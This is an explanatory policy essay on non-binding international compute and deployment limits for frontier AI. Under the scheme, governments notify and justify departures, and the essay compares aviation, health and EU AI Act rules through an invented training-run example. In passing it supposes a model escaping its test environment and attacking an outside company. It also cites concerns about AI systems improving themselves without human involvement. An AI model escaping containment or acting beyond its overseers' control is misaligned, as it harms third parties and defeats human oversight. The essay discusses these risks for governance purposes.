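# Non-binding international limits on frontier AI, with a duty to report and justify departures

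## What a notify-and-justify rule is

A notify-and-justify rule is a duty to report a departure from guidance to a named body and to give reasons for it. Guidance means a non-binding text that recommends limits, and a departure means conduct that does not follow the guidance, whether or not anyone reports it. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such a rule would operate between governments. An international body would publish limits on training or releasing these models. A government could let a developer on its territory exceed a limit without breaking the law, but it would have to notify the body and explain why. A similar domestic rule, known as "comply or explain", lets a listed company disregard a point in a governance code if it tells its shareholders why.

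### Soft limits and binding duties

A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it, and a state that breaks an obligation commits a legal wrong. Soft law is the usual name for international texts, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that state expected conduct without legally requiring it. In their foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton observe that treaty commitments had better prospects at the end of the Second World War, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, than they have now, when formal and informal bodies overlap and compete.

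The legal difference is clearest when a government wants to leave. It can abandon a political promise simply by ceasing to honour it, but leaving a treaty is harder. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party to a treaty with no exit clause cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In practice the two kinds of text may differ less. Finke assumes an AI treaty whose members cannot shut down one another's AI development, and expects that the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is also why governments keep to soft law.

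In a notify-and-justify scheme, "non-binding" describes the limit. It need not describe the duty to report, and two quite different schemes follow from that.

In the version with a soft limit and a binding duty, the limit is advisory but a treaty requires governments to report departures from it. For example, the treaty could let a body recommend limits on training and deployment, and require any party that allows a developer to exceed one to notify the body within a fixed period and give its reasons. Allowing a developer to exceed a limit would then breach the treaty only if the government failed to give this notice and its reasons. International rules on civil aviation and health already require governments to report departures. An AI version would need a negotiated text, enough ratifications to bring it into force, and a body authorized by the treaty to issue the guidance and receive the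 notices.

The version with a soft limit and a soft duty needs much less. Governments could announce both the limits and the promise to report in a summit declaration, and a small secretariat, or the country chairing the group that year, could collect the reports. The Paris Call, a French-led declaration whose signatories promise early warning of serious incidents, pairs a soft text with a soft duty, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* A government that failed to report would face embarrassment and perhaps some diplomatic pressure, but no other government could accuse it of breaking the law.

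Either version depends on a government knowing what its developers do, since it cannot report a training run it doesn't know about. There is little domestic law on this point. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. They found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on a model developer to have its models evaluated. Their sample leaves out the United States and China, where most of the reports would originate, so the 22 percent figure is better evidence of what governments generally do than of what those two do.

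Either version of the scheme could also include verification, peer review or expiry dates, though none of these is part of the definition. Verification means checking another party's claims without relying on its word alone, for instance by inspecting a data centre. Peer review means that other governments examine one government's conduct and the reasons it has given. An expiry date is when guidance lapses unless the body renews it. A scheme could run on self-reporting alone, but other governments would then have little way of telling an honest report from a partial one.

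### What the limits would apply to

The limits that researchers discuss most often concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre, and the two are easy to mix up. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the run gives the total. As an illustration, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, perform

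10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP.

California's Senate Bill 53, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Lawmakers can attach any kind of rule to a threshold, such as a reporting duty, a licence requirement or a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term more narrowly, for the amount of compute above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible. That usage suits a treaty with a binding cap, but under non-binding guidance a developer can cross the threshold without violating anything.

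Regulators use compute as an imperfect proxy for capability and risk because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Finke points out that a cap on compute would not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath it. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), wants the threshold in domestic law to rise over time so that it catches only a small number of frontier systems. A threshold meant to pick out the frontier has to rise as developers build larger models, but one meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach may have to fall as that capability takes less compute to produce.

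On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. It asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Limits based on perplexity follow capability more closely than limits based on FLOP, but a developer can measure perplexity only once it has at least part of a model to test.

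A deployment limit restricts who may use a model, for what, or from when. Public release is the obvious case, but a company can also use a model itself before release, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. A limit that applied only at release would not cover this use. Governments have become concerned about internal deployment because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that this trend had brought AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months", in the words of HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

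As a hypothetical example for training, the body might advise that no developer start a run above 10²⁷ FLOP before a stated date. For public deployment, it might advise that, for the first six months, only vetted security teams use a model able to break into computer networks unaided. For internal deployment, it might advise developers to keep an unreleased model away from work on its successor until outside experts have tested it. The first limit is defined by a number, but the other two require someone to judge what "able" and "tested" mean, and governments could disagree in good faith about whether a departure had taken place.

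### Four messages that are easy to confuse

"Reporting" means several things in AI policy. A notify-and-justify rule concerns only one of them, the report of a departure from a limit. The table shows how such a report differs from the three messages that most resemble it.

| Message | What sets it off | What the sender supplies | Must the sender wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure report | Conduct beyond a recommended limit | The facts and the reasons | No |
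| Threshold notice | An activity above a set size | The facts | No |
| Incident report | Harm, or a serious failure of control | An account of the event | No; the event has already happened |
| Request for permission | A plan that needs approval | Evidence in support of the plan | Yes |

Suppose the international body advises against training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and asks governments to register every run above 10²⁶. For a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the government files a threshold notice but owes no justification, because the run is below the advised limit. For a run of 2 × 10²⁷, it must also file a departure report justifying the run. If the finished model later escapes from its test environment and attacks an outside company, the government owes an incident report, whatever the model's size. Nobody has to wait for consent in any of these cases. A scheme that makes developers wait for consent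 is a licensing system, even if its founders call it notification.

Existing laws and proposals include examples of the other three. Belfield's proposal would require companies to notify their government before a frontier training run, which is a threshold notice. It also involves permission, because only developers that submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky systems. California's law attaches duties to "critical safety incidents". Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but the channel for doing so was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include reports on the use of compute, while four would have an authority approve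 training runs in advance.

The distinction affects what other governments learn and when. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, and a developer can exceed a recommended limit for years without an incident. A threshold notice can arrive early, but it includes no explanation, because the threshold is only the size at which others want to be told. A departure report gives other governments early information and reasons they can question. Unlike a permission requirement, it lets the activity go ahead even if they reject those reasons.

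### Where matters stood in December 2026

No notify-and-justify scheme for frontier AI appears to be in force, and no full proposal for one seems to have been published in the research literature or the news, although an obscure or unpublished draft could exist. Proposals for international limits on compute remain "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and the best-developed ones aim at binding control. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold anywhere in the world. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the idea of reported limits. It argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment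 of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and audit, though this argument supports binding and advisory limits equally.

The most prominent diplomatic initiative is British. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. His principles cover human control, transparency, independent verification and sharing the benefits, and the plan does not aim to stop development. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls it the Manchester Compact and lists incident reporting among its elements. *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes its purpose as internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk and adds that the compact is still only a British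 proposal. Such limits could in principle carry a duty to report and justify departures, but the published elements do not include one.

The compact's final form is undecided. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Burnham will outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from the Greek site Enikos, is more doubtful. Drawing on a Politico analysis, it reports that few people know what shape the compact will take and that Britain will probably open private talks in Florida rather than make any substantive move. The largest obstacle is winning American support. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump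 has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It is uncertain whether he would count a non-binding limit as regulation, but it would be harder to argue that a treaty duty to explain American departures from that limit is not regulation.

There are three broad positions on what governments should do next. Supporters of non-binding limits with reported departures expect governments to accept advice and a duty to explain themselves sooner than they would accept a cap, and expect that having to give reasons will restrain them. Supporters of binding treaties answer that governments will abandon advice as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, so states need obligations they can enforce. These could go as far as an outright ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which Miotti (2026) demands in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While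 We Still Can*. Supporters of national rules would start with the law that each state already controls, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their domestic law before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

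## How the rule would work for compute and deployment limits

Civil aviation and public health have the fullest rules on reporting departures, but an AI scheme could not simply copy either set. Aviation law requires a government to report any departure from an international standard, but not to explain it. Health law requires an explanation, but only from governments that take stricter measures than the World Health Organization (WHO) advises, whereas the AI departures that worry other governments would mostly be laxer. The scheme could also draw on the EU's AI Act, under which a company reports its own model and may argue that it is safer than its size suggests.

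### Aviation: reporting a difference from a Standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, writes the technical rules that allow an aircraft registered in one country to fly safely in others. Its authority comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 37 commits each state to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, and ICAO adopts and amends standards, recommended practices and procedures for that purpose (ICAO, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 2000). These cover areas including airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control, maps and accident investigation.

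ICAO's first Assembly defined a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary and to which states will conform. A Recommended Practice is only desirable, and states will endeavour to conform to it. The Convention's duty to report applies to Standards but not to ICAO's Procedures for Air Navigation Services, which are detailed operating instructions. ICAO explains that the duty does not cover these Procedures because they lack the status of Standards.

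Under Article 38, a government must immediately notify ICAO of the difference if it finds it impracticable to comply with a Standard in every respect, if it cannot bring its own rules fully into line with an amended Standard, or if it considers it necessary to have a rule that differs in any way. When ICAO amends a Standard, a government that keeps its old rule has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to tell the ICAO Council, a body of 36 elected states, or to say what it plans to do. The Council must then inform all other states at once.

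Suppose a Standard called for pilots to have a medical check every six months, and one country required a check only once a year. Its notice would give both intervals, so every other government would know exactly how its requirement fell short, but the country would not have to explain why it chose the longer interval. The World Meteorological Organization's convention is closer to a notify-and-justify rule, because a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must notify the Secretary-General and give its reasons.

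Pilots and airlines need the information as much as governments do, so Annex 15 to the Convention requires each state to publish its significant differences in a national handbook, the Aeronautical Information Publication. This duty is wider than Article 38's because it also covers differences from Recommended Practices and Procedures. Airlines are responsible for knowing what the handbooks contain.

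The Convention lets a state depart from a Standard at home, but other states don't have to accept the result. Under Article 33, they must recognise a country's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if its requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as the international minimum. Under Article 39, if an aircraft failed to meet a Standard of airworthiness or performance when its home country certified it, its certificate must list every detail in which it fell short. A pilot who does not fully meet the Standard for a licence must have a similar list on the licence.

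Article 40 then bars any aircraft or person with such a list from international flying, except with the permission of each state whose territory they enter. Another country may also refuse to register such an aircraft or to allow its use. These consequences require no court ruling or vote to punish anyone, since each state decides for itself what to admit. According to the copy of the Convention published by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the Council must also report infractions to the member states, and take a case to the Assembly if the state at fault fails to act within a reasonable time.

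Lawyers dispute whether Standards with these effects are still soft law. Those who think so can point to Article 38, which lets a government depart whenever it "deems it necessary", without any other body's agreement. The Council also attaches Standards to the Convention as annexes only "for convenience", which suggests they are not part of the treaty itself. On this reading, aviation combines a soft limit with a binding duty to report departures from it.

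The opposing reading rests on the words "will conform" in the definition of a Standard and the undertaking in Article 37 to seek uniformity. Article 12 also puts the rules established under the Convention in force over the high seas, which leaves little room for national variants there. On an intermediate view, a Standard binds every state that has not filed a difference. The choice between these readings matters most when a government neither complies nor notifies. That government has broken only its duty to report if Standards are advice, but it has also broken the Standard if they bind by default.

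An AI treaty could state that a limit remains advisory even for a government that fails to report. Without such a clause, a recommended limit might become legally binding on a government that missed a reporting deadline. Governments that had agreed to the scheme because its limits were non-binding would have good reason to object.

### Health: giving reasons for stricter measures

The International Health Regulations govern how states prepare for and respond to diseases that cross borders. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) notes that the regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out. But the amended text defines WHO's recommendations under them as "non-binding advice", whether they are temporary recommendations for a particular international emergency or standing recommendations for a continuing risk (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of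 amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024).

WHO's Director-General issues temporary recommendations after determining that an emergency exists. These can range from no special measures to quarantine or refusal of entry. Before issuing them, the Director-General must consider the views of the states directly concerned, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence, and whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. Each recommendation expires after three months unless the Director-General extends it, by up to three months at a time. None can last beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency determination.

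Article 43 covers national measures that go beyond this advice. A state may take measures that protect health at least as well as WHO's recommendations would, but it must base them on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO guidance. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on other available information. The measures may not restrict travel and trade, or intrude on people, more than reasonably available alternatives would.

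If a measure significantly interferes with international travel or trade, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours of putting it into effect. Significant interference generally means refusing entry or departure, or delaying it by more than 24 hours. The state must also give WHO the health rationale and relevant scientific information, which WHO shares with other states. WHO may ask the state to reconsider the measure but cannot cancel it. The state must review the measure within three months, and any other state affected by it may ask for consultations.

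Suppose WHO advises screening passengers at airports during an outbreak. Under Article 43, a country that instead bans all arrivals from the affected region has to report and explain the ban, but a country that screens nobody has nothing to report. An AI rule copied word for word from this article would require an explanation from a government that banned frontier training but not from one that allowed a run far above the recommended limit. Its drafters would have to reverse the duty so that it applied to governments that allow more than the recommended limit.

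The 2024 amendments left the substance of Article 43 unchanged, adding only a role for the Director-General in helping the states concerned to consult each other. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected these amendments, so the older wording applies to them unless they withdraw the rejection. In both versions, it is hard to tell which measures the article permits. Habibi and co-authors (2020) published a statement to clarify this in the first year of the covid-19 pandemic. It would help if an AI body published worked examples of acceptable reasons for departures before it needed them.

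### The EU AI Act: a notice from the company

The aviation and health rules apply to governments, which usually know their own regulations. A training run takes place inside a company, so the nearest AI rule starts there. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" in a special class. The European Commission describes this risk as one of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class once its training compute passes a threshold. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the initial threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and training a model with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

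Article 52 requires the company that provides the model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as of 27 July 2026). The duty can therefore arise before training has finished, or even begun. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the official reason, which is that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute in advance.

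The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The company may also argue that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. For example, a developer might argue that a very large model trained only on weather records can only forecast the weather. The company must substantiate its arguments. If the Commission rejects them as too weak, the model stays in the class and the company takes on the duties that go with it.

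The Commission can itself designate a model that nobody has reported, and an alert from the Act's scientific panel can also lead to a designation. A company whose model is designated in this way can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it offers "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission also publishes a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires companies to give notice when a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but it doesn't advise them to stay below it. The company can argue about how the law should classify its model, and an authority can reject those arguments. An international body that received a departure report would have no such power over the training run. The European procedure still offers a useful division of labour, in which the threshold triggers the notice and the company, which knows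 the model best, has to show why the compute figure is misleading.

### An invented run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The following example is invented, including its deadlines and figures. An international body advises against any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold, and against developers using a new frontier model internally until outside experts have tested it. A treaty leaves both limits advisory but requires governments to report and justify departures from them. A company in Country A plans a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and wants its engineers to use early versions of the model during training, before any outsider has tested them. The government of Country A is willing to allow both.

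#### Counting the compute

Whether the run exceeds the limit depends on which compute the guidance counts. Suppose the company expects to use 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the main stage of training and 0.4 × 10²⁷ on later stages that refine the model's behaviour. It also expects to use 0.35 × 10²⁷ on a "teacher" (a separate model whose outputs the new one learns from), 0.15 × 10²⁷ on generating artificial training data, and 0.2 × 10²⁷ on versions that it tries and abandons. The total is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the guidance counted only the main stage, the company could truthfully report 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the run would be within the limit.

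Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for the wide count. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a misleadingly narrow count. Its developer put direct development costs at less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model used as its teacher.

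The invented guidance therefore applies its limit to the whole project. It follows Casper and colleagues in exempting models and data that a developer obtains free from others, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and anyone else could use them too. The exemption does not cover anything the same developer released in the previous six months, so a developer can't publish a half-trained model, download it and restart its compute count at zero. Work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for dangerous abilities, is also exempt, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. The developer must list this work separately and show that it doesn't make the model more capable.

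When a teacher model trains several new models, the guidance counts the teacher's full compute toward each one. Dividing the compute among them would be more accurate, but a company could then bring each model under the limit by claiming that the teacher trained many others. Counting it in full overstates some totals but is harder to game.

Before training, all these figures are forecasts. The company expects to run 200,000 chips at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each for about 116 days, for a total of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using the manufacturer's maximum speed would overstate the total, since chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. If the company's estimate could be wrong by 10 percent either way, the total lies between 1.8 and 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the run is a departure anywhere in that range. For projects closer to the limit, the guidance requires a report if the top of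 the range exceeds it.

Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can spend money to reduce compute, for example by paying people to write data instead of generating it by machine, which takes more compute but less money. The invented scheme has no cost limit, but the notice includes the project's budget. A project with a very large budget and a compute total just below the limit would then attract questions.

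#### From the company to the government

The international duty falls on Country A, so Country A needs a domestic law requiring the company to report the run to the government. In the example, the company must file its notice within two weeks of committing the chips and at least 90 days before training starts. It supplies an itemised count, the model's purpose, its safety plans and, as under Article 52, any argument that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests.

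An office in Country A checks the figures and questions the company. It could be modelled on the national focal point that health law requires each state to have, which WHO can reach at any time. A single contact matters more in an emergency than for handling routine notices, but the same people can do both.

The government then writes its own report, because the state allowing the run owes other governments an explanation. If it merely forwarded the company's letter, it could later disown the contents. To write the report, officials must also decide whether they find the company's reasons convincing. If they don't, domestic law may let them stop the run before it becomes an international matter.

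#### What the report contains

Country A sends its report to the international body 60 days before training starts. The report has a public part and a confidential annex.

| Field | Country A's entry | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Training at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the recommended limit | Public part |
| Responsible parties | The company, and the government office that answers questions | Public part |
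| Timing | Start in 60 days; about 116 days of computing | Public part |
| Compute and cost | Total compute, counting method and margin of error | Public part; itemised count and budget in the annex |
| Reasons | What the model is for, and why a smaller run would not do | Public part |
| Safeguards | What Country A will require in place of the limit | Public part; security details in the annex |
| Site and equipment | Location, chips and network layout | Annex |
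| Review date | End of training, or six months after the start if that is sooner | Public part |

The first field describes the exact difference between the guidance and the plan, as in the aviation rule. The phrase "a run above the limit" would not distinguish a project at 1.01 × 10²⁷ FLOP from one a hundred times as large. Country A files a second report for internal use before outside testing, because that is a separate departure with different dangers and different reasons. In a single report, a strong case for the training run might distract readers from a weak case for using the model early.

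The annex holds details that would help thieves, saboteurs or competitors, such as the location of the data centre and how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The reasons for the departure stay out of the annex so that other governments can read and question them. In the example, only a few technical staff at the international body may read the annex. They confirm publicly that it is complete and consistent with the public figures, without disclosing its contents.

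Even this may be too much for some governments, whose officials may doubt that an international secretariat can keep secrets from foreign intelligence services. This concern would be greatest for military projects. One compromise would let a government withhold a named item if it publicly said that it had done so and explained why. Other governments would then know that the item had been withheld, but not what was in it.

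#### Why notice comes first

Governments can put health measures into effect before telling WHO, because an outbreak may leave no time for consultation. Frontier training runs leave time for earlier notice, since companies book chips and electricity months ahead. Early notice also matters more for AI than for a travel ban, which a government can lift. Once a model exists, somebody may steal it, and other developers may learn from its outputs.

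Advance notice also has drawbacks. It tells competitors what a company is planning, and it relies on estimates that may be wrong. Country A must therefore send a correction within two weeks if the expected total rises by more than 10 percent, and a final count within 30 days of the end of training. The only exception to advance notice is for urgent internal use. If the company needed an untested model to stop a cyberattack in progress, the government could report within 48 hours of allowing its use, as in health law.

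The 60 days are for questions and do not give anyone a veto. A company that suddenly decided to train would still have to wait out the notice period, which is a real restriction, though a modest one for a project that takes months to prepare.

The guidance also has to deal with runs that began before the body issued it. Aviation law gives aircraft makers time to adjust by exempting designs they submit for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard, but three years would cover several generations of AI models. In the example, a run already in progress may continue, but its government has 30 days to report it.

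#### What counts as an adequate reason

Country A explains that the company is building a model to find and repair software flaws in hospitals and power grids. Models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP missed too many serious flaws, but the trend suggests that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would find most of them. The government will have outside experts test the model halfway through training and again at the end, and it will require the company to stop if the experts find abilities that the company's security cannot contain.

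This explanation is adequate in that officials in other countries can examine it. They can ask for the test results, question the trend or suggest that better training data would achieve the same thing with less compute. The test in Article 43 is whether a less restrictive measure would do, and the AI equivalent is whether a smaller departure would do. Country A therefore has to explain why the company needs twice the limit and not, say, 1.3 times. Since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, under the guidance a government can use projections from smaller models as evidence if it labels them as projections.

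By contrast, "the run serves the national interest" is inadequate, because it gives other governments nothing to check. A harder case is a government that says it is exceeding the limit because a rival is about to do so. Rejecting this reason would only encourage governments to invent another. The guidance accepts it if the government identifies the activity it is responding to and says what it would do if the rival held back. Other governments would at least learn that an agreement between the two might bring both back within the limit.

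The body's staff check that a report addresses these points but do not rule on whether the reasons are good enough. If something is missing, they publish the report anyway and mark it as incomplete. If they could send it back and stop the clock, they could delay a run indefinitely over paperwork, and the scheme would in effect require permission.

#### Questions, replies and review

The body publishes the open part of each report within two days and sends it to every participating government. They have three weeks to submit written questions, and Country A has two weeks to answer. Any participating government may ask questions, whereas Article 43 lets only states affected by a measure request consultations. The wider right makes sense for AI because a country can't easily tell in advance whether a model built elsewhere will affect it.

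In the example, Country B asks to see how the company extrapolated from its smaller models, and Country A publishes the curve. Country C asks what the engineers would use the early versions for, and learns that these versions would write part of the code for the company's next model, which is the kind of internal use the guidance was meant to delay. At that point, a little over three weeks remain before training starts.

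The body then asks Country A to reconsider, as WHO can under Article 43. It advises waiting for the outside tests before any internal use, but makes no request about the training run. Country A replies that the run will go ahead and that it will bar internal use until the first round of tests is complete. It withdraws its second report, since there is no longer a departure to explain. The body publishes the questions, its request and the reply together. The treaty would also have allowed Country A to refuse and give its reasons, but failing to reply would have been a breach.

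The start of internal deployment is harder to define than the start of a training run. Developers constantly try out unfinished models, and a rule that covered every trial would produce too many notices. The example counts a use as internal deployment when the model does real work for the company, such as writing code that its engineers keep. "Outside tests" means tests by people the company does not employ, who have enough access to look for the dangers listed in the guidance. A company could still dispute borderline cases, but it would have to make its case to its own government first.

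Country A reviews the departure when training ends, after about 116 days, because that comes before the six-month deadline. It reports the final compute count, the test results, and whether the model finds the software flaws that justified the run. If the company now wants to sell the model for other purposes, the government must say whether its original reasons still hold. If the government misses the review date, the public register lists the departure as unexplained. The six-month deadline is longer than the three months in the health rules because a training run often yields little evidence about the finished model in its first weeks.

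The register could also work like endorsed certificates in aviation. Its entry for the model would state that the company trained it with twice the recommended compute, and list the safeguards that Country A imposed. Another government could read this before buying the model or allowing its sale, and could refuse it, just as Article 40 allows a state to refuse an aircraft with an endorsed certificate. But while an aircraft on an international route has to enter another country's airspace, a company can use a model inside its own data centre for years without offering it abroad, which would leave foreign governments with nothing to refuse.

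## The case for non-binding limits with reported departures

Supporters of non-binding limits expect governments to accept stricter limits, and to be more open about exceeding them, if a departure is legal and they only have to explain it. Scholars of international law and politics developed most of this reasoning from agreements on arms, trade and pollution, before frontier AI existed. Applying it to training runs is an inference.

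Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, ask why governments routinely use non-binding agreements to settle important matters, including how much capital banks must hold. General Motors would hardly sign an unenforceable agreement with its main suppliers. A binding agreement would make governments' promises more credible, and international law has few ways to do that. Governments must therefore see some advantage in leaving their promises non-binding.

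A non-binding promise can still affect conduct because other governments come to expect its maker to keep it. SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, never came into force. President Carter signed it in 1979, and the Reagan administration later said it would not seek ratification. But Reagan also said the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides did so for several years. Such reciprocity is harder to maintain in a large group. As Guzman and Meyer point out, if one small country breaks an agreement with many members, the others are unlikely to abandon it in response.

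### Wider membership

A non-binding text is often easier to approve. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and some have stayed in committee for decades. Officials who know the subject can conclude a non-binding text without Senate approval. A non-binding text also suits a government that has doubts about joining, because it is easy to leave.

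Guzman and Meyer think scholars have overstated the first of these advantages. Authoritarian governments have no independent legislature to satisfy, and in a system like Britain's the government usually controls parliament. Even an American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate. China or Britain could probably ratify an AI treaty quickly if its leaders wanted one, so they would prefer a non-binding text only if they were reluctant to be bound.

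Hadfield and Clark (2026) give this argument some support in *Regulatory Markets*. They observe that efforts to set global standards fail because diverse nations struggle to agree on anything beyond abstract principles. But they propose a different remedy, in which governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Each country would choose the results it wanted, and a regulator could hold licences in several countries. Their account of the problem favours a flexible design, but it doesn't show that governments would agree on a limit such as 10²⁷ FLOP merely because it was non-binding.

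A large membership can also weaken an agreement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) suggests that this may be why agreements with many members tend to require less of them than agreements with few. Only a handful of countries host frontier developers, so a scheme could start with them. Other countries could join mainly to question the first group's reports.

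### More ambitious limits

Negotiators can vary the strictness of an agreement separately from its legal status. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, notes that some agreements require deep policy changes while others confirm existing practice, and that some create no system of review. Guzman and Meyer share his view that soft law can often change conduct more than a treaty would. A government that gives up its demand for a binding text should be able to get stricter terms in return.

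Suppose a government expects its companies to need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within two years. It might refuse any binding cap below 10²⁸, to be sure it could comply, but accept a non-binding limit of 10²⁷. If most of its developers then stayed below 2 × 10²⁷ because of that limit, they would exceed it but still use far less compute than the binding cap would have allowed.

High compliance is a poor goal if governments achieve it by choosing a loose limit. Members of the International Whaling Convention stayed within their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the convention's commission had allowed too much hunting (Chayes and Chayes 1993, *On Compliance*).

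The claim that governments will accept stricter limits if those limits are non-binding is only a prediction about bargaining. A government that dislikes limits may accept the non-binding text without agreeing to stricter terms, and the resulting limit would be both loose and non-binding. Guzman and Meyer also agree with the usual view that, other things being equal, soft law influences conduct less than a treaty does. The stricter terms have to make up for that weaker influence.

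### Lower costs when the facts are uncertain

When a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay the other side damages. A government that breaks a treaty usually loses credibility for its later promises instead, which hurts that government without benefiting anyone else. If other governments retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, they hurt themselves too. Guzman and Meyer conclude that heavy penalties are worth having only if they prevent enough violations, because each penalty governments impose leaves them worse off as a group.

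In an invented example, two governments consider ten equally likely futures. In six of them, both would observe a limit on training even if it were non-binding. In one, they would observe it only if it were a treaty. In the other three, a war scare or a rival's breakthrough would lead one of them to exceed the limit whatever its legal status. If the treaty's restraint is worth 4 units in the one future where it matters, and its heavier penalties do 2 units of harm in each of the three where it fails, the treaty does 4 units of good and 6 of harm, so the governments would do better with a non-binding limit.

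The result depends heavily on how much restraint is worth. If the training run that the treaty prevented would have caused a disaster with a loss of 40 units, the treaty would be much better. Loss avoidance is therefore a more persuasive reason for non-binding limits on moderately risky models than on models that might escape human control.

Governments may also choose the wrong limit, or choose the right one and find it outdated a year later. Hadfield and Clark call the lag between industry innovation and government rule-making the "pacing problem", a term they take from the legal scholar Gary Marchant. If a treaty's amendments need unanimous consent, a single member can block a correction. A government can openly depart from a non-binding limit and invite others to adopt a better one.

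Guzman and Meyer illustrate this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of 45 members whose non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States decided that this policy no longer made sense and negotiated its own nuclear agreement with India in 2005 and 2006. Other members criticised the decision, but the group accepted it in September 2008. Similarly, a government could report a training run above the AI limit, publish evidence that models of that size are safe, and ask for the limit to be raised.

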